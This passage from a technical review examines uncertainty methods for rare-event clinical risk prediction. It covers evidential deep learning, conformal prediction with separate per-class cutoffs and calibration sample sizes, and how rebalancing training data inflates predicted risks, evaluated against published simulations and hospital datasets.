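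Most of the improvement in recall comes from the class weights. On the heartbeat data, recall was 0.694 with the class-averaged loss alone and 0.417 with the learned prior alone. An ordinary network without an evidential layer found mistakes about as well (0.850) as the plain evidential one. Xia and colleagues also cut the number of abnormal heartbeats to a quarter and found that their method lost less recall than the plain version. This changed both the number of rare examples and their share of the data, so the experiment can't show which change lowered recall.

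None of the three datasets contains health records, and the tasks involve predicting a label rather than a risk. The learned prior looks hazardous for risk prediction. In the running example, the inverse class proportions are 100 for the event and about 1.01 for the non-event. If the prior stayed at these target values, a patient with no evidence either way would get a predicted risk of 99%, when the sensible prediction is the event fraction of 1%.

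### What the width of an evidential distribution measures

A more basic objection concerns the evidence itself. It ought to grow as patients accumulate, but Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that for a wide class of evidential losses it has a fixed target. For two outcomes and a true risk r, training on unlimited data leads to

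α₁ = 1 + r/λ, α₀ = 1 + (1 − r)/λ

The total evidence is 1/λ for every patient, however unusual. If λ is 0.01, a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. More data would not reduce it, so the developer in effect sets the width by choosing λ.

The formula also implies that predictions for rare events are biased upward. With the same λ, true risks of 10%, 2% and 0.25% become 10.8%, 2.9% and 1.2%, and the average risk doubles from 1% to 2%. The 1s in the formula act like the artificial patients in Firth's correction, except that their influence doesn't fade as the dataset grows. The proof covers the loss that Xia and colleagues start from. Their class weights change how the evidence is divided between the outcomes, but by the same calculation, every patient still has equal total evidence.

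Without the λ term, the problem reverses. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of how people click on search results, cites proofs that the best distribution then puts all its weight on a single value, leaving no uncertainty. It also gives the main defence of the method, which is to treat it as a useful heuristic, with a penalty and early stopping to prevent the collapse. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the method's uncertainty as relative, not absolute. A hospital could perhaps use it to decide which records to review first, but not to tell a patient that the risk lies between 9% and 11%.

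Networks with limited training may not even rank patients well. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that the training signal vanishes where the evidence is zero, so the network can't learn from the examples it has most to learn from.

### Have these methods held up?

Few studies have tested uncertainty methods directly on health records. Of the 30 studies that Loftus and colleagues reviewed in 2022, 24 used images, five concerned molecules, and one predicted the course of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) still described the use of these methods on health records as limited.

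The best recent result for evidential learning comes from forecasting blood glucose rather than predicting risk. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) checked how often the forecast intervals contained the patient's later reading. Evidential models came much closer to their stated coverage than Monte Carlo dropout, whose intervals were too narrow. This is a fair test because each interval can be compared with an actual reading. An interval around a single patient's risk can't be checked this way, because we only observe whether the event happened, not the true risk. The glucose intervals also have to include the ordinary variation in glucose, and a method can get that right without measuring model uncertainty well.

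Toure and Stephens offer some support for Bayesian networks. On 39,970 photographs of the retina, they used uncertainty to decide which patients to refer and counted how many serious cases the model wrongly classed as safe. Summed over all referral rates, this error was 35% lower with their uncertainty measure for rare classes than with the standard measure of model uncertainty. They also found that how a network represents uncertainty mattered at least as much as the formula for summarising it, and that the measures were less reliable in networks that started from pretrained weights, as Li and colleagues' models did.

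Ensembles and random embeddings have performed best, but only at identifying predictions that would change if the developers retrained the model. There is much weaker evidence that any of these methods gives an uncertainty range of the right width for a patient with a rare outcome, and mathematical analysis counts against standard evidential learning doing so. To address this, Shen and colleagues train models on resampled data, as Riley and colleagues did, and then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those models' predictions. This performed better in their tests than the existing evidential methods, but it requires much of the computation that evidential learning was supposed to save.

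## The case for guaranteeing error rates separately for patients with and without the event

A hospital can check the prediction sets that conformal prediction produces by measuring coverage, the share of patients whose set contains the true outcome. It can't check the interval around a single patient's risk.

### How the method builds a prediction set

Conformal prediction works with any trained model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, which needs a calibration set of n patients whose records the developers did not use in training.

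1. Give each calibration patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Worse predictions get higher scores.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the cutoff, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the error rate that the hospital accepts.
3. For a new patient, calculate the score that each possible outcome would get, and list every outcome whose score is at or below the cutoff.

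With 99 calibration patients and a 90% target (α = 0.1), the cutoff is the 90th score. The guarantee assumes that the new patient and the calibration patients are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, as with random draws from one population. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general,

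1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper limit also requires that no scores are tied. The model itself can be badly wrong. Poor predictions make the sets uninformative, but they don't break the guarantee. A change of hospital can break it, because the new patients may no longer be exchangeable with the old ones.

### How 90% coverage can miss every event

The guarantee is an average over all patients. If 1% of patients have the event, a method could cover 91% of patients without it and none of those with it, and its overall coverage would still be 0.99 × 91% = 90.09%.

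Something similar happens in the running example if its 100,000 patients form the calibration set. A patient without the event has a score equal to the predicted risk, so these scores are 0.0025, 0.02 or 0.1. Patients with the event have scores of 0.9 or more. The cutoff for a 90% target is 0.02, which gives the sets in the first row of the table. The second row uses a separate cutoff for each outcome.

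| | Risk 10% (500 events in 5,000) | Risk 2% (300 in 15,000) | Risk 0.25% (200 in 80,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | neither outcome | non-event | non-event |
| Separate cutoffs | event | both | both |

With a single cutoff, overall coverage is 94.5% (ties push it above the target), but no patient who has the event gets a prediction set that includes it. The patients at highest risk get an empty set. Recalibration wouldn't help, since this model is already perfectly calibrated.

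Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, express the trade as an equation. When overall coverage is exactly on target,

shortfall for events = (non-event fraction / event fraction) × surplus for non-events

At an event fraction of 1%, the ratio of non-events to events is 99, so a surplus of 0.91 percentage points among non-events means a shortfall of about 90 points among events. The equation can't predict this shortfall in advance, because it needs the measured surplus as an input, but it explains why the failure can be so large and so easy to overlook.

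Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov studied molecules, not patients. Of 1,480 compounds, 8% had failed clinical trials because of toxicity. A single cutoff with a 90% coverage target covered 4.2% of these toxic compounds. Using a separate cutoff for each class raised this to 94.6%, but the average prediction set grew from 0.99 to 1.75 labels. In another dataset, where the rare class made up 16%, separate cutoffs raised its coverage from 38.9% to 89.4% and the average prediction set size from 1.12 to 1.49 labels.

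Conformal prediction has had limited use in clinical risk models built on tabular data, according to *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026). The best evidence from health records comes from You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*. They predicted death in hospital from the first day of intensive care, using data on 106,488 patients from 82 hospitals and 58,879 from a single hospital. Their method sets different cutoffs for patients with and without a particular measurement on record, but pools deaths and survivors. With boosted trees and a 90% coverage target, its prediction sets included the true outcome for 89.5% of patients in the 82-hospital database, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Raising the target to 95% increased coverage of deaths only to 47.0%.

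When You and colleagues calibrated by outcome instead, coverage of deaths rose to 90.3%, and 24.6% of patients got a set containing both outcomes. In the single-hospital database, coverage of deaths rose from 41.7% to 91.0%, and 28.4% of patients got a set containing both outcomes.

Sometimes coverage is too low for the survivors rather than for the patients who die. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* tested a GPT model on clinical notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care. The prediction sets covered more than 90% of patients overall, but too few of the survivors.

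### A separate cutoff for each outcome

Class-conditional calibration, also known as Mondrian calibration, ranks the events only against other events and the non-events only against other non-events. Each outcome gets its own cutoff, and the guarantee becomes

P(the set contains the true outcome | the patient has the event) ≥ 1 − α

with the same promise for patients without the event. Exchangeability now has to hold only within each of the two groups, so a change in the event fraction alone does no harm.

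For a model that predicts event or non-event, the two cutoffs act as two thresholds on predicted risk. A patient below both gets the label "non-event", a patient above both gets "event", and a patient between them usually gets both labels. If the model separates the groups very well, the thresholds can cross, and patients between them get neither label (an empty set).

Each cutoff depends only on a ranking within one group, so inflating every predicted risk without changing the order of patients leaves the sets unchanged. The distortion from rebalancing therefore matters much less here than for a clinic with a fixed 5% threshold. With a method that pools the two outcomes, the same inflation can change the sets. When You and colleagues multiplied every predicted odds by four and recalibrated their pooled method, coverage of deaths rose from 16.1% to 59.3%. Dividing the odds by four instead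 reduced it to 2.4%. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, and the ranking of patients by risk never changed.

### Why nine calibration events are a bare minimum

With eight calibration events and a 90% target, the cutoff's rank among the event scores is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9. There is no ninth score, so the method must include the event in every patient's set. With nine events, the rank is exactly 9, and the cutoff is the worst of the nine scores. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method has no usable cutoff when the number of events is at most ⌈1/α⌉ − 2. A 95% target therefore needs at least 19 events, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

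If 1% of patients have the event, a hospital needs about 900 calibration patients, on average, to get nine events. It would need about 1,300 to have a 90% chance of getting at least nine.

A cutoff can be calculated from nine events, but it isn't dependable, because the guarantee averages over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, and the hospital draws only one. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual guarantee in effect assumes frequent recalibration on new patients, which they consider infeasible in clinical practice. They calibrated a classifier of colon tissue images many times with a 90% coverage target. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave a true coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared only when they used 200 images.

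The theoretical figure is almost the same. For scores without ties, the true coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, which gives 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, for 10 images. The next table shows results from this formula for calibration events with a 90% target.

| Calibration events | Patients needed at a 1% event fraction | Middle 90% of possible coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
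| 9 | 900 | 72% to 99% | 23% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 83% to 96% | 11% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 86% to 93% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 88% to 92% | almost 0 |

A study of antimicrobial molecules, *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*, had about 12 active compounds for calibration in one of its tasks. Coverage of active compounds averaged 74.5% against a 90% target, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points over five repeats. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the small number of compounds, but a small sample alone should widen the spread without lowering the average. Their use of the calibration data to recalibrate the model's probabilities may also have contributed. If they set the cutoffs with the same compounds, those compounds' scores would look better than the scores of new ones.

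### Sepsis deaths at four targets

In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used class-conditional calibration for patients with sepsis in intensive care. They trained boosted trees on the first day's data to predict death in hospital. The AUROC was 0.858 in 4,187 test patients, of whom 691 died.

| Target | Deaths with "survival" only | Survivors with "death" only | All patients with both outcomes |
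|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 109 (15.8%) | 502 (14.4%) | 716 (17.1%) |
| 90% | 77 (11.1%) | 361 (10.3%) | 1,229 (29.4%) |
| 95% | 28 (4.1%) | 182 (5.2%) | 2,073 (49.5%) |
| 99.9% | 1 (0.1%) | 43 (1.2%) | 3,130 (74.8%) |

The error rates are close to their targets for both groups, which is good evidence that the method works on ordinary hospital data when the patients come from the same source. The last row is less reliable than it looks, because a 99.9% target requires 999 calibration deaths and the calibration set of 3,349 patients probably contained about 550.

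Yang and colleagues report that the same model made 438 errors with conformal prediction at the 90% target and 1,449 without it. Almost all of the improvement comes from not counting a prediction of both outcomes as an error. For the comparison, they set an ordinary decision threshold that missed the same number of deaths, 77, and gave 1,372 false alarms. The conformal version gave 361 false alarms and predicted both outcomes for another 1,012 survivors, a total of 1,373. It therefore turned about a thousand false alarms into referrals. Whether that is an improvement depends on the burden of a referral and what the clinician can do with it.

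### Referring uncertain patients

A prediction set translates easily into an action. In the scheme of Li, Liu and colleagues, the system clears a patient without review if the set contains only the non-event, flags the patient if the set contains only the event, and refers the patient to a clinician if the set contains both outcomes or neither.

Meijerink and colleagues used a simpler rule that refers the least confident predictions, but it can leave many missed events among the patients who are not referred. In the running example, the rule refers the 10% risk group, and the system labels the remaining 95,000 patients "non-event", which misses half of the events. The label is still right for 99.5% of these patients, so a hospital that checked accuracy only among them would not notice the missed events.

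Conformal prediction with one cutoff can fail in the same way. Li, Liu and colleagues applied a model developed on one group of lung cancer patients to 123 others, 28 of whom died within two years. In each of 200 random splits, they used 31 patients to correct the average predicted risk, 31 to calibrate the cutoffs and 61 for testing. The system sent every patient to review before the correction and only 42.5% after it. Overall coverage was still 91.0% after the correction, but the system cleared 39.0% of the patients who later died.

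Separate cutoffs reduced that share to 1.7%, mainly by sending 95.6% of patients to review. The calibration sets contained about seven deaths on average, fewer than the nine needed. With 51 calibration patients and about 12 deaths, 84.9% of patients still went to review, so the shortage of deaths explains only part of the workload. The model was also weak, since 14.8% of the patients it cleared with a single cutoff died, compared with 22.8% of the whole group.

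Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, compared coverage and referral rates under a single cutoff for both classes and a separate cutoff for each. Their 15 datasets range from credit card fraud to 101,766 hospital admissions, with readmission within 30 days as the event. Averaged over all 15, the single cutoff covered 30.5% of the rare class and referred 12.5% of cases, while separate cutoffs covered 92.2% and referred 38.3%. For readmissions, a version that also accounts for costs covered 94.9% of events and referred 24.1% of patients.

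Singh and colleagues set the cost of a missed event at 10 and that of a false alarm at 1. The average cost per case was 0.143 with separate cutoffs and 0.340 with an ordinary decision threshold based on those costs. The first figure seems to leave out the cost of reviews. If each review costs 0.5, referring 38.3% of cases adds 0.19, and the total of about 0.33 is almost the same as for the ordinary threshold. Elsewhere, Singh and colleagues report a clear advantage at that review cost, 0.313 against 0.510. But the ordinary threshold refers nobody, so its average cost should not depend on the cost of a review, and the two figures given for it, 0.340 and 0.510, are inconsistent. In the paper's analysis, the saving also disappears if reviewers make mistakes in 18% of cases or more.

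### Bounding the events that a system dismisses

Class-conditional calibration with a 90% target already limits the share of events that a system wrongly clears to at most 10%, on average over possible calibration sets. A hospital that wants a stronger guarantee can ask for high confidence in the one cutoff it will use. Suppose it clears only patients whose predicted risk is below that of every calibration event. With 29 calibration events, 10% or more of all events can fall below this cutoff only if none of the 29 is among the 10% of events with the lowest predicted risk. The chance of this is at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. So 29 events are enough for 95% confidence that the system wrongly clears no more than 10% of events, while nine are enough for the average guarantee. Risk-controlling prediction sets are a general method of this kind, and Kladny and colleagues exempt the method from their criticism.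 In the lung cancer data, however, it sent every patient to review.

In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) bound a different quantity, the cancer rate among the people a system dismisses. They use mammograms rather than health records. During training, they repeatedly recalculate a dismissal threshold and penalise the model for any cancer whose score comes near it. They then use a fifth of the cases to set a final threshold, aiming to catch 98% of cancers, and test it on the rest. For a Canadian screening programme, the test set had 4,797 cases, including 119 cancers. The system dismissed 19.7% of the cases, and the cancer rate among those dismissed was at most 0.70%, with 99% confidence.

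These figures imply one missed cancer among roughly 947 dismissed cases. The same calculation for one missed cancer out of 119 gives an upper limit of about 5.5% on the share of cancers that the system dismisses, so the data can't confirm that it catches 98% of them. When events are rare, the event rate among dismissed patients differs greatly from the share of all events that are dismissed. In the running example, only 0.25% of patients in the dismissed lowest-risk group have the event, but that group has 20% of all events.

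### What a set tells a clinician

A prediction set that contains both outcomes rules out neither. In the sepsis data at the 90% target, 17.7% of the patients given such a set died, compared with 16.5% of all test patients. A clinician who sees this set learns only that the patient's risk is about average, and the predicted risk itself would have been more informative. Advocates reply that these sets identify patients for whom the system shouldn't decide alone. Yang and colleagues found some support for this among survivors. Those whose set contained both outcomes stayed in intensive care for a median of 89 hours, compared with 55 hours for those whose set contained only "survival".

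When the event is rare, nearly every prediction set can contain both outcomes. In the running example, separate cutoffs give both outcomes to 95% of patients, because the lowest-risk group contains 20% of the events and a rule that may miss only 10% can't clear the whole group. The number of such sets falls only if the model ranks patients better or the hospital accepts more missed events. Lowering the target to 75% leaves no patient with both outcomes, but the system then clears 200 patients who have the event.

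A set that names only the event is also easy to misread as meaning that the event is likely. At the 75% target, the patients with a 2% risk get this set because their records are unusual for people without the event but not for people with it. Conformal prediction therefore can't replace a calibrated risk when a clinician has to weigh a treatment's benefit against its harm, though the clinician could use both.

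### Coverage for one patient

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) argues that coverage is guaranteed only on average across a population, not for any single prediction set. In its example, 95% of a skin clinic's patients are white and 5% are black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients would still meet a 90% target.

Calibrating by outcome controls the error rate for each outcome as a whole, but the rate can still vary widely among patients with the same outcome. When You and colleagues calibrated this way, they covered 90.3% of all deaths, including every death among the third of patients with the highest predicted risks but none in the lowest third.

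No method can eliminate this gap. For a patient with a given record and a given outcome, the prediction set either contains the outcome or doesn't, so a guarantee for every such patient would require including both outcomes in every set. The missed deaths also don't prove that the model was wrong, since fewer than 1% of patients in the lowest third died.

You et al. tried a compromise with six cutoffs, one for each outcome in each third of patients ranked by risk. Coverage of deaths in the lowest-risk third rose from zero to 91.6%, but the prediction sets for 63.7% of all patients included both outcomes. Some cutoffs were based on as few as 18 deaths, and coverage of these low-risk deaths varied from 82.8% to 100% between splits of the data.

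## Does rebalancing improve or damage risk estimates?

Inflated risks don't change the prediction sets of a conformal method with a separate cutoff for each class, but they can mislead a clinic that acts on the risks themselves. Rebalancing raises the predicted risks, and for a model that fits its training data well, simple arithmetic gives the size of the increase.

### How a 5% risk becomes 84%

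Suppose 1% of all patients have the event, and 10,000 of them have a true risk of 5%. Of these 10,000, 500 have the event and 9,500 do not. To balance the whole dataset by undersampling, the developer keeps every event but only one non-event in 99. That leaves 500 events and about 96 non-events in this group, so 84% of the remaining patients have the event, and a well-fitted model will predict that risk for the next patient like them. Oversampling gives 49,500 events and 9,500 non-events, again 84%. Class weights of 99 to 1 have the same effect.

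In general,

odds in the training data = true odds × [(1 − τ) / τ] × [s / (1 − s)]

where τ is the event fraction in the population and s is the event fraction after rebalancing. With τ = 1% and s = 50%, the odds rise 99-fold, and a true risk of 1% becomes 50%. A milder ratio of one event to four non-events still multiplies the odds by about 25 and turns 1% into 20%.

Every patient's log-odds rise by the same amount, ln 99 (about 4.6) at full balance. The ranking and the AUROC therefore don't change, the calibration slope stays at 1, and the calibration intercept should be about −4.6. Piccininni and colleagues derive the relation in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* and illustrate it with two simulations and data from the International Stroke Trial.

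In the running example, fully balancing the classes raises the predicted risk of all 100,000 patients above the 5% threshold. Treating them all has a net benefit of 1,000 − 99,000/19 = −4,211, compared with 263 for the calibrated model. The clinic could recover the right decisions by raising its threshold to 84%, but only if it knew that the developer had rebalanced the data.

Some researchers have interpreted the same inflation as an improvement. According to van den Goorbergh and colleagues, a 2014 paper by Wallace and Dahabreh concluded that undersampling improves probability estimates for the rare class because it lowered the Brier score among patients with the event. Any method that raises every patient's predicted risk will lower the score in that group. In the running example, fully balancing the classes cuts the Brier score from 0.89 to 0.16 among the 1,000 patients with the event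 but raises it from 0.009 to 0.137 across all patients.

### Logistic regression in 24 simulated settings

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used simulations to test whether fitted models follow this arithmetic. Their training sets had 2,500 or 5,000 patients, 3, 6, 12 or 24 predictors, and event fractions of 30%, 10% or 1%, which gave 24 settings. The true model had an AUROC of about 0.75. In each setting they drew 2,000 training sets, fitted ordinary and ridge logistic regression to the original data and to three rebalanced versions, and tested every model on 100,000 new patients.

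| Event fraction | Odds multiplied by | Expected intercept | Median intercepts after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | 9 | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | 99 | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Without rebalancing, the median calibration intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. Rebalancing never raised the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it, especially with rare events, small training sets and many predictors. SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling also pushed the calibration slope below 1, which does not follow from the arithmetic. This is probably due to overfitting, because both methods make a few real events look like many.

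Rebalancing changed the predicted classes. At an event fraction of 1% and a threshold of 0.5, models trained without rebalancing had a median sensitivity of 0% and specificity of 100%. Rebalancing brought sensitivity and specificity closer together, but so did setting the threshold at the event fraction without rebalancing.

The same paper repeats the comparison with 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour. The tumour was malignant in 20% of them. The models used the woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths on its inner wall. All the models had an AUROC of 0.79 or 0.80. The untreated models had intercepts of 0.05 and 0.06, while the rebalanced models' ranged from −1.32 to −1.50, close to the −1.44 that the formula gives for the 518 cancers among 2,695 training patients. At thresholds of 0.3 and above, the rebalanced models had a negative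 net benefit, so referring nobody to a specialist surgeon would have been better than following their predictions.

This is strong evidence for logistic regression, but the simulations favour it because the true risks followed a logistic formula and the models contained the right predictors. They provide little evidence about models that have to discover complicated patterns, where advocates of rebalancing expect a benefit.

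### Where rebalancing helped: support vector machines and random forests

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), again including Van Smeden and Van Calster, extended the test to more flexible models in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. The paper covers 18 simulated settings, with event fractions of 50%, 20% and 2%, 8 or 16 predictors, and training sets of half, exactly or twice the recommended minimum size. For each simulated dataset, the researchers built 30 models by combining six kinds of model with five treatments of the data: no correction, undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE, and SMOTE followed by removal of patients whose nearest neighbours mostly had the other outcome.

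Two of the six kinds of model, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, undersample during training. At an event fraction of 20%, the formula gives an intercept of −1.39 for balanced data, and these two had median intercepts of −1.27 and −1.30 even when the data had not been rebalanced beforehand. The table shows the other four kinds at an event fraction of 2%, with 8 predictors and 1,797 training patients, of whom about 36 had the event.

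| | Untreated | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC: logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AUROC: support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUROC: random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| AUROC: XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Slope: logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Slope: support vector machine | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
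| Slope: random forest | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Slope: XGBoost | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The gain for support vector machines is large, and a shifted threshold can't explain it. A support vector machine is fitted to find the boundary that best separates the two classes, and software then converts each patient's distance from that boundary into a risk. The fitting does not minimise cross-entropy, so the argument that a proper loss leads to the true risks does not apply. Random forests also gained, by 0.02 to 0.04. For both kinds of model, undersampling brought the calibration slope closer to 1, but the average predicted risk was still far too high.

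A developer with these data would have had little reason to choose either model, because plain logistic regression reached 0.84 without any correction for imbalance. On balanced data, the support vector machine was the best of the six models, at 0.86, so it can capture patterns that logistic regression doesn't. But the balanced data had about 193 events instead of 36, so the comparison doesn't show whether the balance or the extra events made the difference. Even the largest training set with an event fraction of 2% had only about 144 events.

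Carriero and colleagues then predicted death within 90 days of admission to intensive care in 34,098 patients from MIMIC-III, 17% of whom died. They trained on only 976 patients, the recommended minimum for 13 predictors, and tested on the rest. Every form of rebalancing made the models overestimate risk. Rebalancing also lowered AUROC for every kind of model except the support vector machine, which gained slightly. A random forest trained without rebalancing had the best AUROC. In the simulations, random forests had often stayed well calibrated after oversampling, but in the hospital data they did not.

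These results are consistent with older work. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* describes a 2022 preprint by Elor and Averbuch-Elor in which balancing improved the predictions of weak learners but not those of strong ones.

### Ten clinical datasets

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen and colleagues, working independently of the Dutch and Belgian group, collected ten clinical prediction tasks with 605,842 patients in total. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain their models, changing only the class proportions. Event fractions ranged from 1.9% to 34.9%, and the models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks.

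Rebalancing rarely improved the ranking of patients by risk. The typical change in AUROC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling (too small to distinguish from no change) and −0.01 with SMOTE. Some losses were much larger. Among 5,636 people with raised blood sugar, AUROC for cardiovascular death fell from 0.73 to 0.65 with undersampling and 0.62 with SMOTE. In the Singapore diabetes registry, Tan and colleagues also found a lower AUROC with SMOTE-NC than without oversampling.

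The intercepts allow a closer check of the arithmetic than any in the paper. The next table compares the intercepts reported for six of the models with the value the formula gives for full balance.

| Task and model | Event fraction | Expected | Untreated | Under-sampling | Over-sampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.67 |
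| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |

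Undersampling produced almost exactly the expected shift in all six. Logistic regression shifted by the expected amount whatever the method, but the boosted trees that predicted death within 48 hours shifted much less after oversampling or SMOTE. A flexible model can learn to recognise the duplicated patients, give them a high risk and leave most other patients near their old one. Its average error is then smaller, but it has overfitted to the copies. The slopes in this task fit that explanation, falling from 0.87 for the untreated model to 0.66 after oversampling and 0.71 after SMOTE.

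For sepsis, the developers had modelled survival, which 92.6% of patients achieved, so balancing the classes pushed the predictions down instead of up. The intercept moved from −0.46 to about 2.5, the value the formula gives. Patients' predicted chances of survival were too low, which means their risk of death was overestimated.

Three of the other results need care.

- The "original" model of cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30, nearly the same as its oversampled version (−3.29). Its Brier score was 0.201, when giving everyone the average risk would have scored about 0.03. It behaves like a model that somebody had already balanced, perhaps through class weights. The paper does not explain it, and the comparison can't show what rebalancing does to an untreated model.
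- A random forest for low blood sugar in intensive care had a slope of 0.11 before any rebalancing, so its predictions were far too extreme. Undersampling raised the slope to 0.56 and AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, the clearest gain in the paper. There were about 68,000 events, so scarcity can't be the explanation. The precision-recall area fell from 0.22 to 0.19, though, and the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118. A forest with such a poor slope may simply have needed different settings, and the paper does not compare undersampling with better tuning.
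- For low blood sugar over the coming week, balancing moved the intercept only to about −1.0, where the stated event fraction of 9.6% implies −2.2. The untreated model's Brier score of 0.138 is also worse than a constant prediction would score at that fraction (0.087). The test data probably contained many more events than the paper states.

The intercepts may also come from the same regression as the slopes. If so, they measure average error only where the slope is near 1, and the forest's intercept of −2.73 doesn't mean that its average predicted risk was badly wrong.

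Larger datasets give similar results. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* describes a study of 1,566 models, developed and externally validated on four health databases, in which oversampling and undersampling generally did not improve AUROC and led to overestimated risks. It also cites a 2026 preprint on more than 1.8 million surgical patients, in which the model trained on the natural class proportions had the highest net benefit.

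Most of the evidence, but not all, shows that oversampling harms risk estimates. The same review found 14 studies on PubMed that measured calibration both with and without oversampling. Nine reported worse calibration after oversampling, four reported no harm and one reported mixed effects. In the review's own benchmark, SMOTE worsened the Brier score in 470 of 636 combinations of dataset and learning method (74%). Duplicating patients has little effect on some tree-based models, which makes the exceptions less surprising.

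### An AUROC of 0.96 after oversampling

The most favourable clinical results come from Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*. They predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days for 7,570 urology patients in Amsterdam, 10% of whom were readmitted. They compared six kinds of model on the original data and after undersampling, SMOTE at four ratios, and ADASYN, a relative of SMOTE.

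| AUROC | Original | Undersampling | SMOTE to 50% | ADASYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Support vector machine | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Welvaars and colleagues conclude that rebalancing improved performance overall but made the models overestimate the risk of readmission. They argue that such a model could still be useful where clinicians only need to pick out patients at very low or very high risk.

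The size of the gains is suspicious. The researchers correctly split off the test patients before rebalancing, but they calculated the scores by five-fold cross-validation "per dataset". If the folds came from the rebalanced data, the scores have the same leak that resampling before the split would cause.

The precision figures support this reading. For logistic regression, precision rose from 0.53 on the original data to 0.58, 0.65, 0.69 and 0.71 as SMOTE raised the share of events from 20% to 50%, while AUROC stayed at 0.77. Precision on real patients should have fallen, because a rebalanced model flags many more people. With an AUROC of 0.77, a balanced model might have a sensitivity and specificity of about 70% each. Its precision would then be 21% if 10% of patients had the event, but 70% on a test set artificially balanced to 50% events, which is close to the reported 0.71.

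Undersampling creates no copies, so its results don't have this problem. It raised AUROC by only 0.01 for XGBoost and the random forest, and neither gain was statistically significant. The gains were larger for the support vector machine (0.06) and the neural network (0.04). The small gains for the tree-based models agree with the simulations by Carriero and colleagues. The neural network's gain modestly supports the argument that networks learn better from balanced data, although it comes from a single hospital and about 530 readmissions in the training set.

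### Reversing the shift with a formula

If rebalancing multiplies every patient's odds by 99, dividing the predicted odds by 99 should undo it and turn a predicted risk of 67% back into 2%. This prior-shift formula is King and Zeng's intercept correction expressed in odds, and it requires only the event fractions before and after rebalancing. Piccininni and colleagues recommend a correction of this type for models trained on artificially balanced data.

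The formula is exact when two conditions hold. First, rebalancing must change only how many patients are in each class, not the mix of patients within a class. Second, the model's predicted risks must fully reflect the new class proportions. Undersampling meets the first condition, apart from random sampling variation, and in the table of six clinical models it also met the second.

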